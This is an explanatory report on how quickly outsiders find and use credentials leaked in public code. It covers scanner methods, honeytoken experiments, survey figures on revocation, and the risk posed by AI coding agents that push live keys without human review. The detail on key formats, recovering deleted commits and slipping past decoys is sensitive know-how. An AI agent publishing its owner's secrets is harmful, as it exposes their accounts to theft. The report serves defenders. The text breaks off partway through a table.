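# How quickly leaked credentials are exploited, and what that means for responding to leaks caused by AI agents

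## What a leaked credential is and what happens after it leaks

A credential, or secret, is a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to a computer system. Passwords are the familiar kind, but software mostly relies on API keys, access tokens and private keys, which let one program use another without a person typing anything. A credential leaks when outsiders can read it. This often happens when a developer writes a key into source code and uploads the file to a public website, where anyone can copy it.

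Outsiders look for such mistakes with scanners, programs that search newly published code or text for strings that look like credentials. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, a 2026 study, warns developers who leak a key on GitHub, the most popular code-hosting site, that they have about five minutes before a scanner picks it up. Truffle Security sells scanning software, so it has an interest in an alarming number. But if five minutes is even roughly right, few owners could respond by hand in time, and defenders need to know which parts of the response they can speed up or skip.

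### Why holding the string is enough

An API is the interface through which programs call a service, and an API key is a string that the caller includes in the request. API keys differ greatly in what they give access to. The keys described in Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* tie a request to a customer's project for quotas and billing. Google explains that such a key does not identify the caller, and the service does not check the caller's permissions. A stranger who copies one can use up the project's quota or add to its bill.

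An access key for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing service, has two parts, an ID and a secret, and a request needs both, according to AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*. AWS's *Secure access keys* states that anyone with both parts has the same access as the key's owner. The damage from a leak therefore depends on the owner's permissions. An administrator's key can give access to a whole account, while a key that can only read one storage folder exposes only that folder.

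Access tokens are strings that a service issues so that a program can act on a user's behalf. Many are bearer tokens, which any party in possession of the token can use in every way that any other holder can. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, gives this definition. The server checks that the token is valid and then serves the request, without requiring proof that the sender is the person who first received the token. A token is limited by its scope (the list of things it permits) and its lifetime, which is 3,600 seconds in the standard's example. Once a token expires or its issuer revokes it, the server returns an error.

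A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person, and it has no password. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*, the program signs a short statement with a private key, exchanges the statement for an access token, and then acts as the service account. A thief with the private key can do the same. Google Cloud considers such a key potentially more valuable to an attacker than a password, because a second sign-in step often stops an attacker who has a stolen password, and service accounts have no such step. These keys also never expire by default.

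A private key is one half of a mathematically linked pair, and its holder proves possession by signing data that others verify with the public half. Developers use private keys to log in to remote machines over SSH, and websites use them to prove their identity to browsers. Private keys and AWS secrets are not strictly bearer tokens, because the holder signs with them instead of sending them. This keeps them from anyone who intercepts a request, but anyone who finds a private key file in public can use the key unless the owner has encrypted the file with a passphrase.

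### How a key reaches the public

Most developers track their code with Git, a program that records versions of a project. The project and its recorded history form a repository. Each recorded version is called a commit, and Git labels it with a hash, a long string of characters computed from its contents. Commits stay on the developer's machine until the developer pushes (uploads) them to a server such as GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can read the current files and every earlier version, and anyone can fork it, which creates a linked copy under another account.

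A key becomes public when someone pushes it to a public repository, or later, if the owner makes a private repository public. Google Cloud warns about the second case because owners may not check the commit history for keys before they change the setting.

A program can find the new commit through GitHub's Events API, a public feed of pushes and other activity. *Puntos de conexión de la API de REST para eventos*, the Spanish edition of the API's reference page, confirms that reading the feed takes no special permission. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Brizinov reads the feed without logging in. Each push event includes the repository's name and the hash of the newest commit, which is enough for a program to download the commit and search it.

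Sources differ on how quickly events appear in the feed. The reference page gives a delay of 30 seconds to six hours, whereas Brizinov gives a few seconds. GitHub (2025) announced that events, which could previously take up to eight hours to appear, would be available "almost immediately" from October 2025. The reference page's figure is probably out of date, because the page also lists a 90-day storage period for events. GitHub cut that period to 30 days in January 2025, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed, /timeline* (2024). Scanners should now see a push sooner than they could two years ago.

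Volume is a bigger obstacle than delay for anyone scanning GitHub for leaked credentials. Brizinov counts millions of events an hour across GitHub, but a registered user can make only 5,000 requests an hour to the API that returns commit details. To cover everything, a scanner needs several accounts, another way to download the data, or a good filter.

Many keys are easy to recognise because the services that issue them use a fixed prefix, as Meli, McNiece and Reaves point out in *How Bad Can It Git?*, a 2019 academic study of GitHub. AWS key IDs for long-term credentials start with AKIA, followed by sixteen capital letters or digits, and Google API keys start with AIza. The rest of the key is still random, but the prefix lets a scanner find the key among billions of lines with a simple text pattern. The secret half of an AWS key has no such prefix, so a scanner looks for it in the lines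 around the ID. Defenders use the same patterns, and GitHub itself scans public commits for key formats that service providers have registered.

### One leak, step by step

The following leak is imaginary, and so are its clock times.

1. At 10:00 a developer pushes a configuration file to a public repository. The file contains a live AWS key, meaning one that AWS still accepts.
2. At 10:03 a stranger's scanner sees the push in the feed, downloads the commit and matches the AKIA pattern.
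3. At 10:04 the scanner makes a validity check, a harmless request whose only purpose is to learn whether the key works. For AWS keys this is usually a command named get-caller-identity, which returns the identity behind the key.
4. At 10:20 abuse begins. Someone lists the owner's storage, copies data from it and starts servers to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.
5. At 11:30 the owner detects the leak, thanks to an email from a researcher.
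6. At 11:50 the owner decides to act, and at 12:00 AWS begins to refuse the key. This last step is revocation.

Time to first use is the time between a credential's publication and the first attempt by any outsider to use it. Here it is four minutes. The validity check counts as a use, although abuse doesn't start until sixteen minutes later. That gap can be much longer, and some checks come from researchers or security firms that never abuse the keys.

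Containment time runs from publication to the moment the credential stops working:

containment time = detection + decision + revocation

In the example, containment time is 90 + 20 + 10 = 120 minutes. If containment time is shorter than time to first use, the key no longer works when the outsider tries it. Otherwise, the outsider could use the account for the difference between the two times, which is 116 minutes here. Faster containment still limits the damage in that case.

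The time spent deciding how to respond is easy to overlook. Revoking a key breaks any software that depends on it, so owners prefer rotation, which means issuing a replacement, moving the software to it and then revoking the old key. Someone first has to find out what software uses the key. According to Truffle Security, the developer who leaked a credential often lacks permission to revoke it. In the meantime, a cloud provider can quarantine the key, which removes its dangerous permissions without deleting it.

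Real leaks do not always follow this order. The owner or the provider may notice before any outsider does. Some credentials are never checked for validity. GitGuardian, another seller of secret detection, notes that scanners cannot automatically test generic passwords and private keys because the string does not show which system accepts it. Revocation may also come too late to end an intrusion. Google Cloud warns that an attacker with broad editing rights can create new keys for existing service accounts, and those keys keep working after the owner revokes the leaked credential.

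Coding agents change the owner's side of this timeline. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and commits code with little or no human review of each step. It needs access to real services to do useful work, so live credentials often sit in the files and settings it can read. It can write, commit and push a file within seconds, which removes the pause in which a human developer might reread the change and spot the key. People who leak a key sometimes realise it a minute later, but an agent's owner may not know that the agent has published anything until an alert arrives. A key in a public commit looks the same to a scanner whether a person or an agent put it there.

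### Why removing the key does not disable it

Removing a leaked key from the code, which is most people's first reaction, does not disable it. GitHub only stores the text, while the service that issued the key, such as AWS, controls whether it works. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore tells users to revoke or rotate the secret first, and adds that they may then not need to clean up the repository.

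Deleting the file or reverting the commit also doesn't fully remove the credential. Git saves the change as a new version and keeps the old one in the history, where a single command can print it.

A more thorough developer rewrites the history and force-pushes, which replaces GitHub's version of the branch with the new one. Brizinov demonstrates the result by committing a file with a password in it to a test repository, moving the branch back by one commit and force-pushing. A fresh download no longer contains the password, but anyone who has the old commit's hash can still open it on GitHub's website, under a notice that it belongs to no branch. The first four characters of the hash can be enough, which leaves 65,536 combinations to try. The public feed also includes the full hash, and GH Archive, an independent project, has saved that feed for more than a decade.

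Force-pushing can even draw attention to the mistake, because a branch reset of this kind appears in the archived feed as a push with zero commits. Brizinov used that signature to search for hidden secrets. GitHub's 2025 changes remove commit counts from new push events, which makes this filter harder to apply, but the older archive remains. GitHub also warns that a colleague with an earlier copy can compare it with the cleaned version and see exactly what was removed.

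Deleting the whole repository also fails, because GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network (Leon, *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Truffle Security). When the owner deletes the original, a fork becomes the root of the network, and the original's commits remain accessible through any fork, including commits that the fork never copied. GitHub documents this behaviour and treats it as intended. Dylan Ayrey, Truffle Security's chief executive, said in IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024) that users tend to assume a fork is a separate copy.

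Making the repository private does not remove copies that scanners have already taken. Truffle Security points out that deletion also prevents the owner from looking up which key was in the code, so they may not know which one to revoke.

On the self-hosted edition of GitHub, an administrator can permanently purge a deleted commit once no branch, tag, pull request or fork refers to it. Leon and Brizinov therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that deleted commits stay available forever, or seem to. But a single remaining reference blocks the purge, and an administrator can't remove copies on other people's computers. Even if every copy were removed, the key would still work.

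### How a honeytoken records use

Owners of real leaked keys rarely publish their logs, so researchers who want to measure how quickly outsiders use leaked keys plant decoys. A decoy credential, called a honeytoken or canary, does no harm when someone uses it and raises an alert. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes a system that Bourke and Grzelak built at the software company Atlassian. It creates genuine AWS keys and attaches a policy to each that denies every action on every resource. Anyone who tries a key gets an error. AWS logs the attempt, a small program checks the log against a list of decoys, and the owner gets an email or phone call.

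The alert contains the IP address the request came from, the action attempted and the name the client software reported. If each decoy is put in only one place, the alert also shows which place leaked. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) describes an alert that showed someone testing the key through a commercial VPN, using a Python script on a Windows machine running Linux tools. Pack could not trace the person past the VPN.

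Alerts from Canarytokens, a free service run by the security company Thinkst, first pass through Amazon's logging system, and Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* puts the resulting delay at 2 to 30 minutes. The time in the log entry is therefore a better measure of when a key was used than the arrival of the alert email, which could make a key used after five minutes appear to have been used after 35. Some uses of a key also once left no trace in the main AWS log, so an attacker could test a decoy key without triggering an alert. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes the remedy, a second check against the separate record that AWS keeps of when each key was last used.

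A decoy key that grants no access cannot show what its finder would have done with a working one, and a request made with it is not enough to tell whether the finder is a thief or a security company. Truffle Security notes that some scanners recognise AWS canary keys and avoid using them, so a decoy that triggers no alerts may still have been found within minutes.

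## Repository scans: how many credentials leak and how long they keep working

A honeytoken shows when outsiders use one planted key. To learn how many real keys are public and how long they keep working, researchers have to search code and test the keys they find. The largest recent scan found more than half a million working credentials in public GitHub repositories, most of them more than two years old. Their ages don't show how long a leaked key normally works, because a scan for working keys misses those that have already been revoked.

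### How a scan works

Meli and colleagues began by checking about 50 popular services and found 15 kinds of API key, from 11 platforms, with fixed formats too distinctive to occur by chance. They added four kinds of private key, which start with a standard header line, and wrote a text pattern for each kind. They left out passwords, because a password can be almost any string.

A string can match the pattern without being a real key. Sample code often contains placeholders, such as a key with the word EXAMPLE in the middle. Meli and colleagues therefore calculated each string's Shannon entropy, an estimate of how random it is:

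H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are character i. A string of sixteen identical letters has an entropy of 0, and a string of sixteen different characters has an entropy of 4 bits. The researchers rejected any string with an entropy more than three standard deviations from the average for its key type. They also rejected strings containing a common English word of at least five letters, or a run of four characters such as AAAA or ABCD. Fewer than 1% of the unique matches in their live search failed these tests, so for keys with a fixed format, the tests add little to pattern matching.

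Scanners rely on entropy and the surrounding text to find passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. They make more mistakes with these secrets because ordinary software contains many random-looking strings that aren't secrets.

The last step is to check with the issuing service whether each key works, which can greatly reduce the count. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's free scanner. It found roughly two million candidates for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the failed candidates were matches for GitHub tokens. TruffleHog's pattern for these tokens matches any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, including many tracking IDs and file fingerprints, and only 119 of the 1.9 million matches were live tokens. Telegram tokens have a more distinctive format, and 186 of 219 matches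 worked. Some of the rejected strings, especially for services such as Stripe and AWS, were real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced.

Scanners also miss real keys. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compares three scanners on the same files. Gitleaks missed a key when it was directly followed by any one of eight of the sixteen characters tried, all common in real code. TruffleHog found no AWS keys when a file contained the key ID without the secret half, but found all of them when both were there. In realistic settings files, TruffleHog found 83% of all credentials.

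Researchers can sometimes test a leaked private key by working out from the context which system accepts it. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian started with more than 500,000 leaked private keys of the common RSA type and picked out 4,802 that appeared in GitHub-related code near an App ID, the number that identifies a program with its own GitHub access. GitGuardian used the App IDs to test the keys, and 474 still worked. *Private Key Leaks* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of GitGuardian and Google, compared 945,560 leaked private keys with public records of website certificates. It matched 42,690 keys and found 2,622 certificates that were still valid. The remaining keys, about 95% of the total, may give access to servers or to nothing. Counts of live credentials leave out such keys, so those counts are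 minimums.

### How many credentials leak

The 2019 study by Meli and colleagues is still the best academic baseline, and it did not come from a company that sells scanners. From 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018, the researchers continuously searched GitHub for new files that might contain keys. They also searched an April 2018 snapshot of about 13% of public repositories, which contained 2.3 billion files. Together, the two searches found about 200,000 different keys in more than 100,000 repositories. Only 3.5% of the keys appeared in both, which suggests that each search alone missed many keys. The continuous search found a median of 1,793 new keys a day.

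For ethical reasons, the researchers never tried a key, even to check whether it worked. They call a key "valid" if it has the right form. They examined 240 candidates by hand in their original repositories to judge whether each was a real secret that someone had published by mistake, and from this they estimated that 89% of the whole collection were. Most of the AWS leaks were also complete, since the secret half was within five lines of the key ID in at least 80% of files in the live search.

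Meli and colleagues also measured how soon a stranger could find a new key. Once a minute for 24 hours, they pushed a known string to GitHub and searched until it appeared. The median delay was 20 seconds, and the longest was a little over four minutes. A single account that repeated the searches every half hour, within GitHub's limits, could see about 99% of the matching files. So even in 2018, an outsider with one free account could find most new keys soon after they were pushed. The experiment measured only the time until a key became searchable and did not test how soon anyone would try to use one.

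GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on 2024, which the company describes as the largest yearly jump it has recorded. But the number of public commits rose by 43%, to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Developers published more secrets mainly because they published more code, although GitGuardian also found a higher leak rate in commits written with one AI coding agent.

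GitGuardian's total is much larger than the number of keys a thief could use. About 45% of the secrets are generic, meaning they do not match the format of any particular service. GitGuardian removes harmless strings with a machine-learning filter, which it estimates is about 99% precise based on internal tests, but a string that passes the filter may still be a key that no longer works. When GitGuardian tested 24,008 secrets from configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, 2,117 (8.8%) worked.

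Totals also depend on who counts and when. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) put the 2024 total at 23.8 million. The company later improved its filter and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which cut that figure to about 21 million. The 34% rise is correctly measured from the revised figure, so that both years are counted with the same filter. GitHub, which sells its own secret-scanning product, counted more than 39 million leaked secrets for 2024, nearly twice GitGuardian's revised figure.

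For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched a copy of 224 million public repositories, about 58 billion files, that others had assembled to train AI models and completed on 7 August 2025. In late July 2026, it tested every candidate with the service that had issued it and found that 543,699 different credentials still worked. The largest group was Google Cloud service account keys, with 69,041. For comparison, Truffle Security found about 22,000 working credentials when it scanned all of GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller code-hosting sites, in autumn 2025.

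The half million is a minimum for GitHub too, because the copy contains only the current version of each repository's main branch. It leaves out keys that developers deleted from their files but never revoked, and outsiders can still recover those from the repository's history.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

Meli and colleagues checked the keys from their live search every hour for the first day, and then once a day, to see how many had been removed. Owners removed about 6% of the keys in the first hour, a little over 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days, so an owner who had not reacted within a day was unlikely to react soon. None of the owners who removed a key but kept the repository had rewritten its history. The study did not track revocation, so some of the keys left in place may have been revoked, and some of the removed keys may still have worked.

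GitGuardian has tested directly whether leaked credentials are revoked. Its headline is "64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid", but the 64% refers only to credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022. When GitGuardian retested that set, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. The set excludes secrets that GitGuardian had no way to test and keys that were already dead when it first tried them. A key that its issuer revokes within seconds may therefore never enter the set. The result can't be applied to all of the roughly 14 million secrets that GitGuardian counted for 2022. GitGuardian also writes that the surviving keys have been usable for four years, but by January 2026 a key leaked in December 2022 had been public for just over three.

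Even with those limits, this is better evidence about lifetimes than a one-off scan, because GitGuardian started with a group of working keys and followed it forward. More than half still worked after three years. GitGuardian also found that 66% of keys leaked in 2023, 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025 were still valid. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 keys had therefore stopped working by the following January, and the share was only 13 percentage points higher for keys leaked three years earlier.

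Early revocations explain this pattern. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 newly leaked GitHub secrets for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked, and most owners who had revoked a key had done so in the first three days. A one-month study can't show that the remaining keys are never revoked, since some owners will have acted later. Leon's numbers fit GitGuardian's well. In both, about a quarter of working keys stop working soon after the leak, and the rest do so gradually.

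Truffle Security's scan of 224 million repositories suggests a much longer lifetime. The median credential had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The company dated each leak by the file's last change, so a leak looks more recent than it was if someone edited the file afterwards.

The median key age of 784 days also seems to be counted to the wrong date. Truffle Security writes that it counted each key's age up to the day of the test in July 2026. However, 63% of the keys were in files last changed before 29 February 2024, 880 days before the test, so the median must have been higher than 880 days. The figure fits if the company counted only to August 2025, when the copy of GitHub was complete. In that case, the median age at the test would be about 1,139 days, just over three years.

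Whichever figure is right, it describes only the keys that had not yet been revoked. Suppose developers leak 100 keys every day, and owners revoke 90 of them after one day and never revoke the other ten. After 1,000 days, a scan finds the 90 short-lived keys from the latest day and 10,000 that will never be revoked. The long-lived keys make up more than 99% of the results, so the median age of the keys found is about 500 days, even though a typical leaked key works for only one day.

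The effect is especially strong in Truffle Security's data because almost a year passed between the copy and the test, so any key whose owner revoked it within about 50 weeks of the leak is missing. The phrase "Nobody Revoked Them" in the title is true of all 543,699 keys only because the researchers excluded revoked keys.

The same problem affects Truffle Security's evidence that leaks are becoming more common. The company divided the number of live credentials from each year by the number of files last changed in that year. This rate rose from 3.72 per million files in 2014 to 9.54 in 2022 and 11.62 in the first seven months of 2025, even though GitHub began blocking many recognisable keys by default in 2024. But owners have had longer to revoke older keys, so the rate would rise even if developers had always leaked credentials equally often.

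GitGuardian's figures give a rough estimate of this effect. If 77% of the keys from 2025 still work and only 64% of those from 2022 do, 2025 would look about 20% worse than 2022 even if keys leaked at the same rate in both years. Truffle Security's figure for 2025 is 22% higher than its figure for 2022. The two companies sampled different keys at different times, so the close match is partly luck. Still, revocation could account for most of the rise since 2022, which is consistent with GitGuardian's finding that secrets per commit fell in 2025.

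### What the surviving keys open

A key can work for years because it gives access to nothing its owner still cares about. Truffle Security examined this for AWS in *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), which it published alongside the launch of a product that analyses leaked AWS keys. On 10 August 2026, it retested 10,616 keys that its scanners had found working over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. It then used read-only requests to AWS to check what each key could access.

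Most of the accounts were nearly idle. Among the 1,059 keys that could read billing data, the median account had spent three cents in July 2026. Fifty accounts had spent more than $1,000, and nine of those had spent more than $10,000. Truffle Security suggests that a typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment that costs its owner nothing, so the owner has no reason to replace the key. Half of the 2,903 keys with a readable creation date were created more than five years ago, though they may have leaked later.

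A leaked key can be dangerous even when the account's bill is small, because a thief with the right permissions can start expensive servers in an account that has been empty for years. Only 9.5% of the accounts with readable budget settings had any spending alert, so many owners would learn of the theft from the bill.

The researchers linked 817 live keys to businesses, and 768 of those gave full control of the company's AWS account. Of these, 526 were root keys, which belong to the account itself and no one can restrict. Across the whole set, 130 live root keys controlled management accounts, from which a company runs all its other AWS accounts.

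Truffle Security could read user permissions with only 1,157 of the 7,590 keys. It found administrator rights on 84% of those users, but that percentage is less reliable because an administrator's key is much more likely to let someone read permissions. Another 929 keys, or 12%, carried AWS's quarantine restriction. AWS had noticed those leaks and limited the keys, but the owners had not revoked them.

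GitHub App keys show a similar spread. GitGuardian found working keys for 440 apps, 59% of which were installed in only one place, which suggests they are small internal tools that people forget. But one key was for an app that about 300 organisations had installed, and it allowed changes to their code. According to Mascellino, that key leaked in January 2024, and the app's maintainer replaced it after GitGuardian warned them.

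### Keys in web pages

Repository scans miss keys that become public only when a company builds its website. Developers often keep a key out of the source code by storing it in a separate setting and referring to it by name. When a build tool combines the site's scripts into one file, called a bundle, it can replace the name with the key. Every visitor's browser then downloads the key as part of the bundle, though the key never appears in the repository.

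Demir and colleagues searched for such keys in a September 2025 crawl that had loaded each site's front page as a browser would. The 1,748 working credentials appeared on 9,804 websites because many sites load the same third-party script. JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposures, and at least 62% of those were in bundles. One AWS key gave root access to several services of a bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system. The 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 3,496 of them through a single token.

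The working keys had been on the web for an average of 12 months. The researchers calculated this by searching for those keys in older crawls, up to five years back, so this average also leaves out keys that were revoked quickly.

The researchers then emailed the owners, many of whom removed the exposed credentials without revoking them. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on web pages had halved, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working credentials had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Nearly six months after the emails, 660 credentials still worked.

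One owner had deliberately published an AWS key that could only add records to a single data stream, and accepted the risk of junk data and higher costs. A validity check would count that key as live, just like the bank's. Other owners who called their keys safe turned out not to know how much access the keys gave.

### Whether anyone exploited the keys

A validity check shows only whether a service accepts a key when the check is run. The logs of the service and the owner record who else has tried the key, so none of these scans can measure how many of the keys thieves have used, or how soon after the leak they used them.

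Scans occasionally turn up hints of misuse. Meli and colleagues found 564 Google API keys in the repositories of one user, who seemed to be copying YouTube videos to other websites and switching between keys to avoid usage limits. The researchers suspected that the user had obtained the keys fraudulently, but could not confirm it.

Truffle Security's billing data give another hint about misuse. An account that was charged three cents in July 2026 was not paying for large-scale cryptocurrency mining that month. But a thief could have copied data at almost no cost, and owners who receive a huge bill are likely to revoke the key before the scan, which leaves those cases out of the sample.

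Even the owner of a leaked key may be unable to tell whether someone misused it. In June 2025, the software company BuildBuddy leaked a key that allowed changes to its main repository. After GitGuardian warned the company, it took the affected app down and reported no sign of malicious use. But anyone holding such a key can request access tokens that look exactly like the app's own, so a careful intruder would have been hard to distinguish from the app.

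## Planted keys in public code: how soon someone uses them

No legitimate program uses a planted key, so every request made with one comes from an outsider, whereas the owner of a real key has to separate an intruder's requests from those of the owner's own software. Companies, consultants and individuals have run tests with planted keys since at least 2018, and in most of the tests on GitHub, someone used the key within ten minutes. But most of the early requests just checked whether the key worked, and some came from security companies. The tests are therefore good evidence of how soon strangers try a leaked key, but much weaker evidence of how soon a thief does damage with it.

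### How the experiments work

Researchers publish a decoy key and measure the time until the first request that uses it. All the experiments described here used AWS keys, which suit the purpose because thieves want them and researchers can easily lock them down.

The log shows when someone tried a key, but they may have found it much earlier. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) points out that GitHub gives owners no record of who has read a public repository, so they can only detect a visitor who uses the key. Some other sites count page views. Bourke and Grzelak posted decoy keys on a paste site, where anyone can publish text. Each post had about 60 views within a few minutes, but nobody tried any of the keys for at least 12 hours.

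Researchers also have to decide what the key permits. A decoy that permits nothing is safe, but most visitors leave almost at once. Bourke and Grzelak found that most tried one or two actions and gave up, while a few ran scripts that attempted everything an AWS key can do. Other researchers grant limited access to see more of what visitors do. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a 2025 test by Entro, which sells software for managing machine credentials. Entro's keys let visitors look up information about the account but not run its AI models. *CloudKeys in the Air* has the most permissive design. For that study, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built whole AWS environments for intruders to take over.

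How the keys are planted can also affect who tries them. Pack told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) that he named his GitHub repository "Canaries" and added a note inviting criminals to try the keys and asking everyone else to ignore them. A cautious thief who read the note would have stayed away, though an automated scanner might not have detected it.

### The Codatus experiment

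Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test of what happens when an owner makes a private repository public. Codatus is developing a product that warns owners about such changes and plans to sell it for $99 a month. In *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, peternovakdev writes that the test came out of building that product.

Codatus put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories. It made each repository public for one of five periods, ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The earliest use came six minutes after a repository became public, and most first visits came at around eight minutes.

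Nobody used a key from the 15 repositories that were public for only 60 seconds, but 15 is too few to show that a minute is safe. If each key independently had about an 18% chance of being used, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody used any of them. The repositories weren't really independent either, since the same few scanners were watching all of them.

Outsiders used the keys 139 times, and Codatus traced all the requests to three sources. One operation, running on two rented servers, made 126 validity checks with keys from 32 repositories and kept rechecking the keys for a day. A server running TruffleHog made one validity check for each of eight repositories. Only the other five requests, fewer than 4% of the total, went further. They came from a single server, which used keys from two repositories to list the accounts' virtual machines and database tables.

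The three sources used keys from at most 42 repositories, assuming no overlap. At least 33 of the 75 keys were therefore not used during the experiment, including at least 18 from repositories that were public for more than a minute. Codatus overstates its result when it writes that after six minutes "the internet is reading it", because six minutes was the fastest case and many keys were never used.

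However, some outsiders found keys without using them. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about nine of the repositories, and a service called leakscanner emailed about another. Codatus could not link any of the 139 requests to either sender. Someone may therefore have collected a key even if there is no record of its use.

Outsiders made 38 of the 139 requests after the repository was set back to private, using keys they had already copied.

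AWS quarantined the keys after GitHub reported them, but not until 4.5 to 9 hours after the repositories became public. A thief who arrived six minutes after the repositories became public would have had hours to use the key's full permissions. In two earlier tests on GitHub, AWS acted within about two minutes. Those researchers pushed new commits, whereas Codatus made existing repositories public. This may explain both the slower quarantine and why Codatus' first visitors arrived later than those in some earlier tests. GitHub lists pushes and visibility changes as different kinds of event, so a scanner that watches only for pushes would miss a visibility change.

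### Earlier experiments on GitHub

The one-minute figure that security companies often repeat dates back to at least 2020. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes a test by a website that reviews security products, and *It takes hackers 1 minute to find and abuse credentials* (2020) reported on the test that October. The first intruder used the keys one minute after the leak, requested details of the account's servers, users and permissions from AWS, and finished within four minutes of the leak.

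Comparitech then published a key belonging to a second user. Within a minute, AWS received more than 1,000 requests using that key to start servers, all of the largest size available. AWS suspended the user automatically. Across the whole test, the requests came from 547 IP addresses, most of them within an hour of publication.

The 1,000 requests are the best evidence from any of these tests that abuse can begin within a minute, because checking whether a key works doesn't require a thousand large servers. But Comparitech describes the set-up confusingly. It doesn't give the number of keys, and it describes the first user as having no permissions but also full access to AWS's virtual servers. The second user had read-only access to those servers, so the attempts would probably have failed even without the suspension.

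To make a planted key look like an accidental leak, Unit 42 researchers in 2023 copied randomly chosen public projects, committed a key to a random file and deleted it immediately, so that it remained only in the project's history. According to Unit 42's timeline, AWS quarantined the key at 13:30:22, and an automated operation that had found it made its first request at 13:34:15. Unit 42 says that request came within five minutes of the leak.

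AWS's quarantine would have stopped the attack, so the researchers kept removing it to see what the attacker would do. The attacker made more than 400 requests in seven minutes across many AWS regions and started large servers to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals who pays whom. The first request came within five minutes of the leak and the rest took another seven, so about twelve minutes fits the data better than Unit 42's conclusion that the attacker can launch a full mining operation within five. The twelve-minute estimate applies only to a key that AWS has not quarantined.

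No attacker used the keys that Unit 42 planted in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary text characters, although TruffleHog can find keys in that form. So even on GitHub, a key can go unnoticed if it isn't in the format that scanners look for.

Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, ran a test from January to May 2023 and recorded the first use of a decoy key on GitHub after two minutes. The most common request, at 25% of the total, was GetCallerIdentity, which checks whether a key is valid. Most visitors looked around briefly and gave up. This activity is less dramatic than Orca's summary that "attackers weaponized our leaked keys within minutes".

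The most persistent visitor tried to read data, and Orca suspects it was one attacker using two addresses in Mumbai. Its first request came about five minutes after publication, so someone else must have made the request at two minutes. Orca doesn't identify that earlier visitor, and it may not have been an attacker, since GitGuardian's scanner was among the most active users of the keys. Two minutes is therefore a sound measurement of the time to first use, but an attacker may have taken longer.

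Orca also tested what happens when an owner deletes a key from the current files but leaves it in the commit history. After the new commit, outsiders scanned the old commits again and used the key, although fewer did so than after the original leak.

In Entro's 2025 test, which covered GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, the first attempt to use a planted key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. To see what the account could pay for, one visitor looked up its spending and another asked nine times which AI models were available. The nine requests apparently came from a Firefox browser, which suggests that a person made them manually. Entro's restrictions then blocked hundreds of attempts to run the models.

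Entro never saw a call to GetCallerIdentity, the usual way to check that a key works. Cabra suggests that attackers now avoid it because defenders watch for it, but that can't be true of scanners in general, since Codatus recorded 134 validity checks in 2026. An attacker who requests the account's spending can skip the usual check, because that request also confirms that the key works.

In 2026, Truffle Security committed decoy keys to a repository on each of three code-hosting sites. The GitHub key was used 43 times in its first hour, mostly for validity checks. Truffle Security warns that developers have about five minutes, which fits the other experiments, but its published data can't confirm this because they don't include the time of first use.

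### Results on other sites

Two studies from 2024 each compared many places where a key might leak. In one, Idan Ben Ari of the consultancy Cybenari put one decoy key in each of about a dozen places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times, and prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translation of the study, gives the method and the places where nobody used the key. Clutch Security, which sells protection for machine credentials, did the other study, reported in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes a small test on GitLab. Its author had counted eleven earlier tests, most of which used GitHub.

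| Year | Who ran it | Number of keys | First use on GitHub | First use elsewhere | What the users did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bourke and Grzelak, Atlassian | New keys every half hour for about a week | Not tested by name | Unnamed Git host: 30 minutes; paste site: 12 to 48 hours | Mostly one or two actions |
| 2020 | Comparitech | Not stated | 1 minute | Not tested | Mapped the account; tried over 1,000 times to start servers |
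| 2023 | Orca Security | 1 or 2 on GitHub; others in eight more kinds of place | 2 minutes | Storage buckets: 8 hours; Amazon's container registry: 4 months; Docker Hub: none | Mostly validity checks and reconnaissance |
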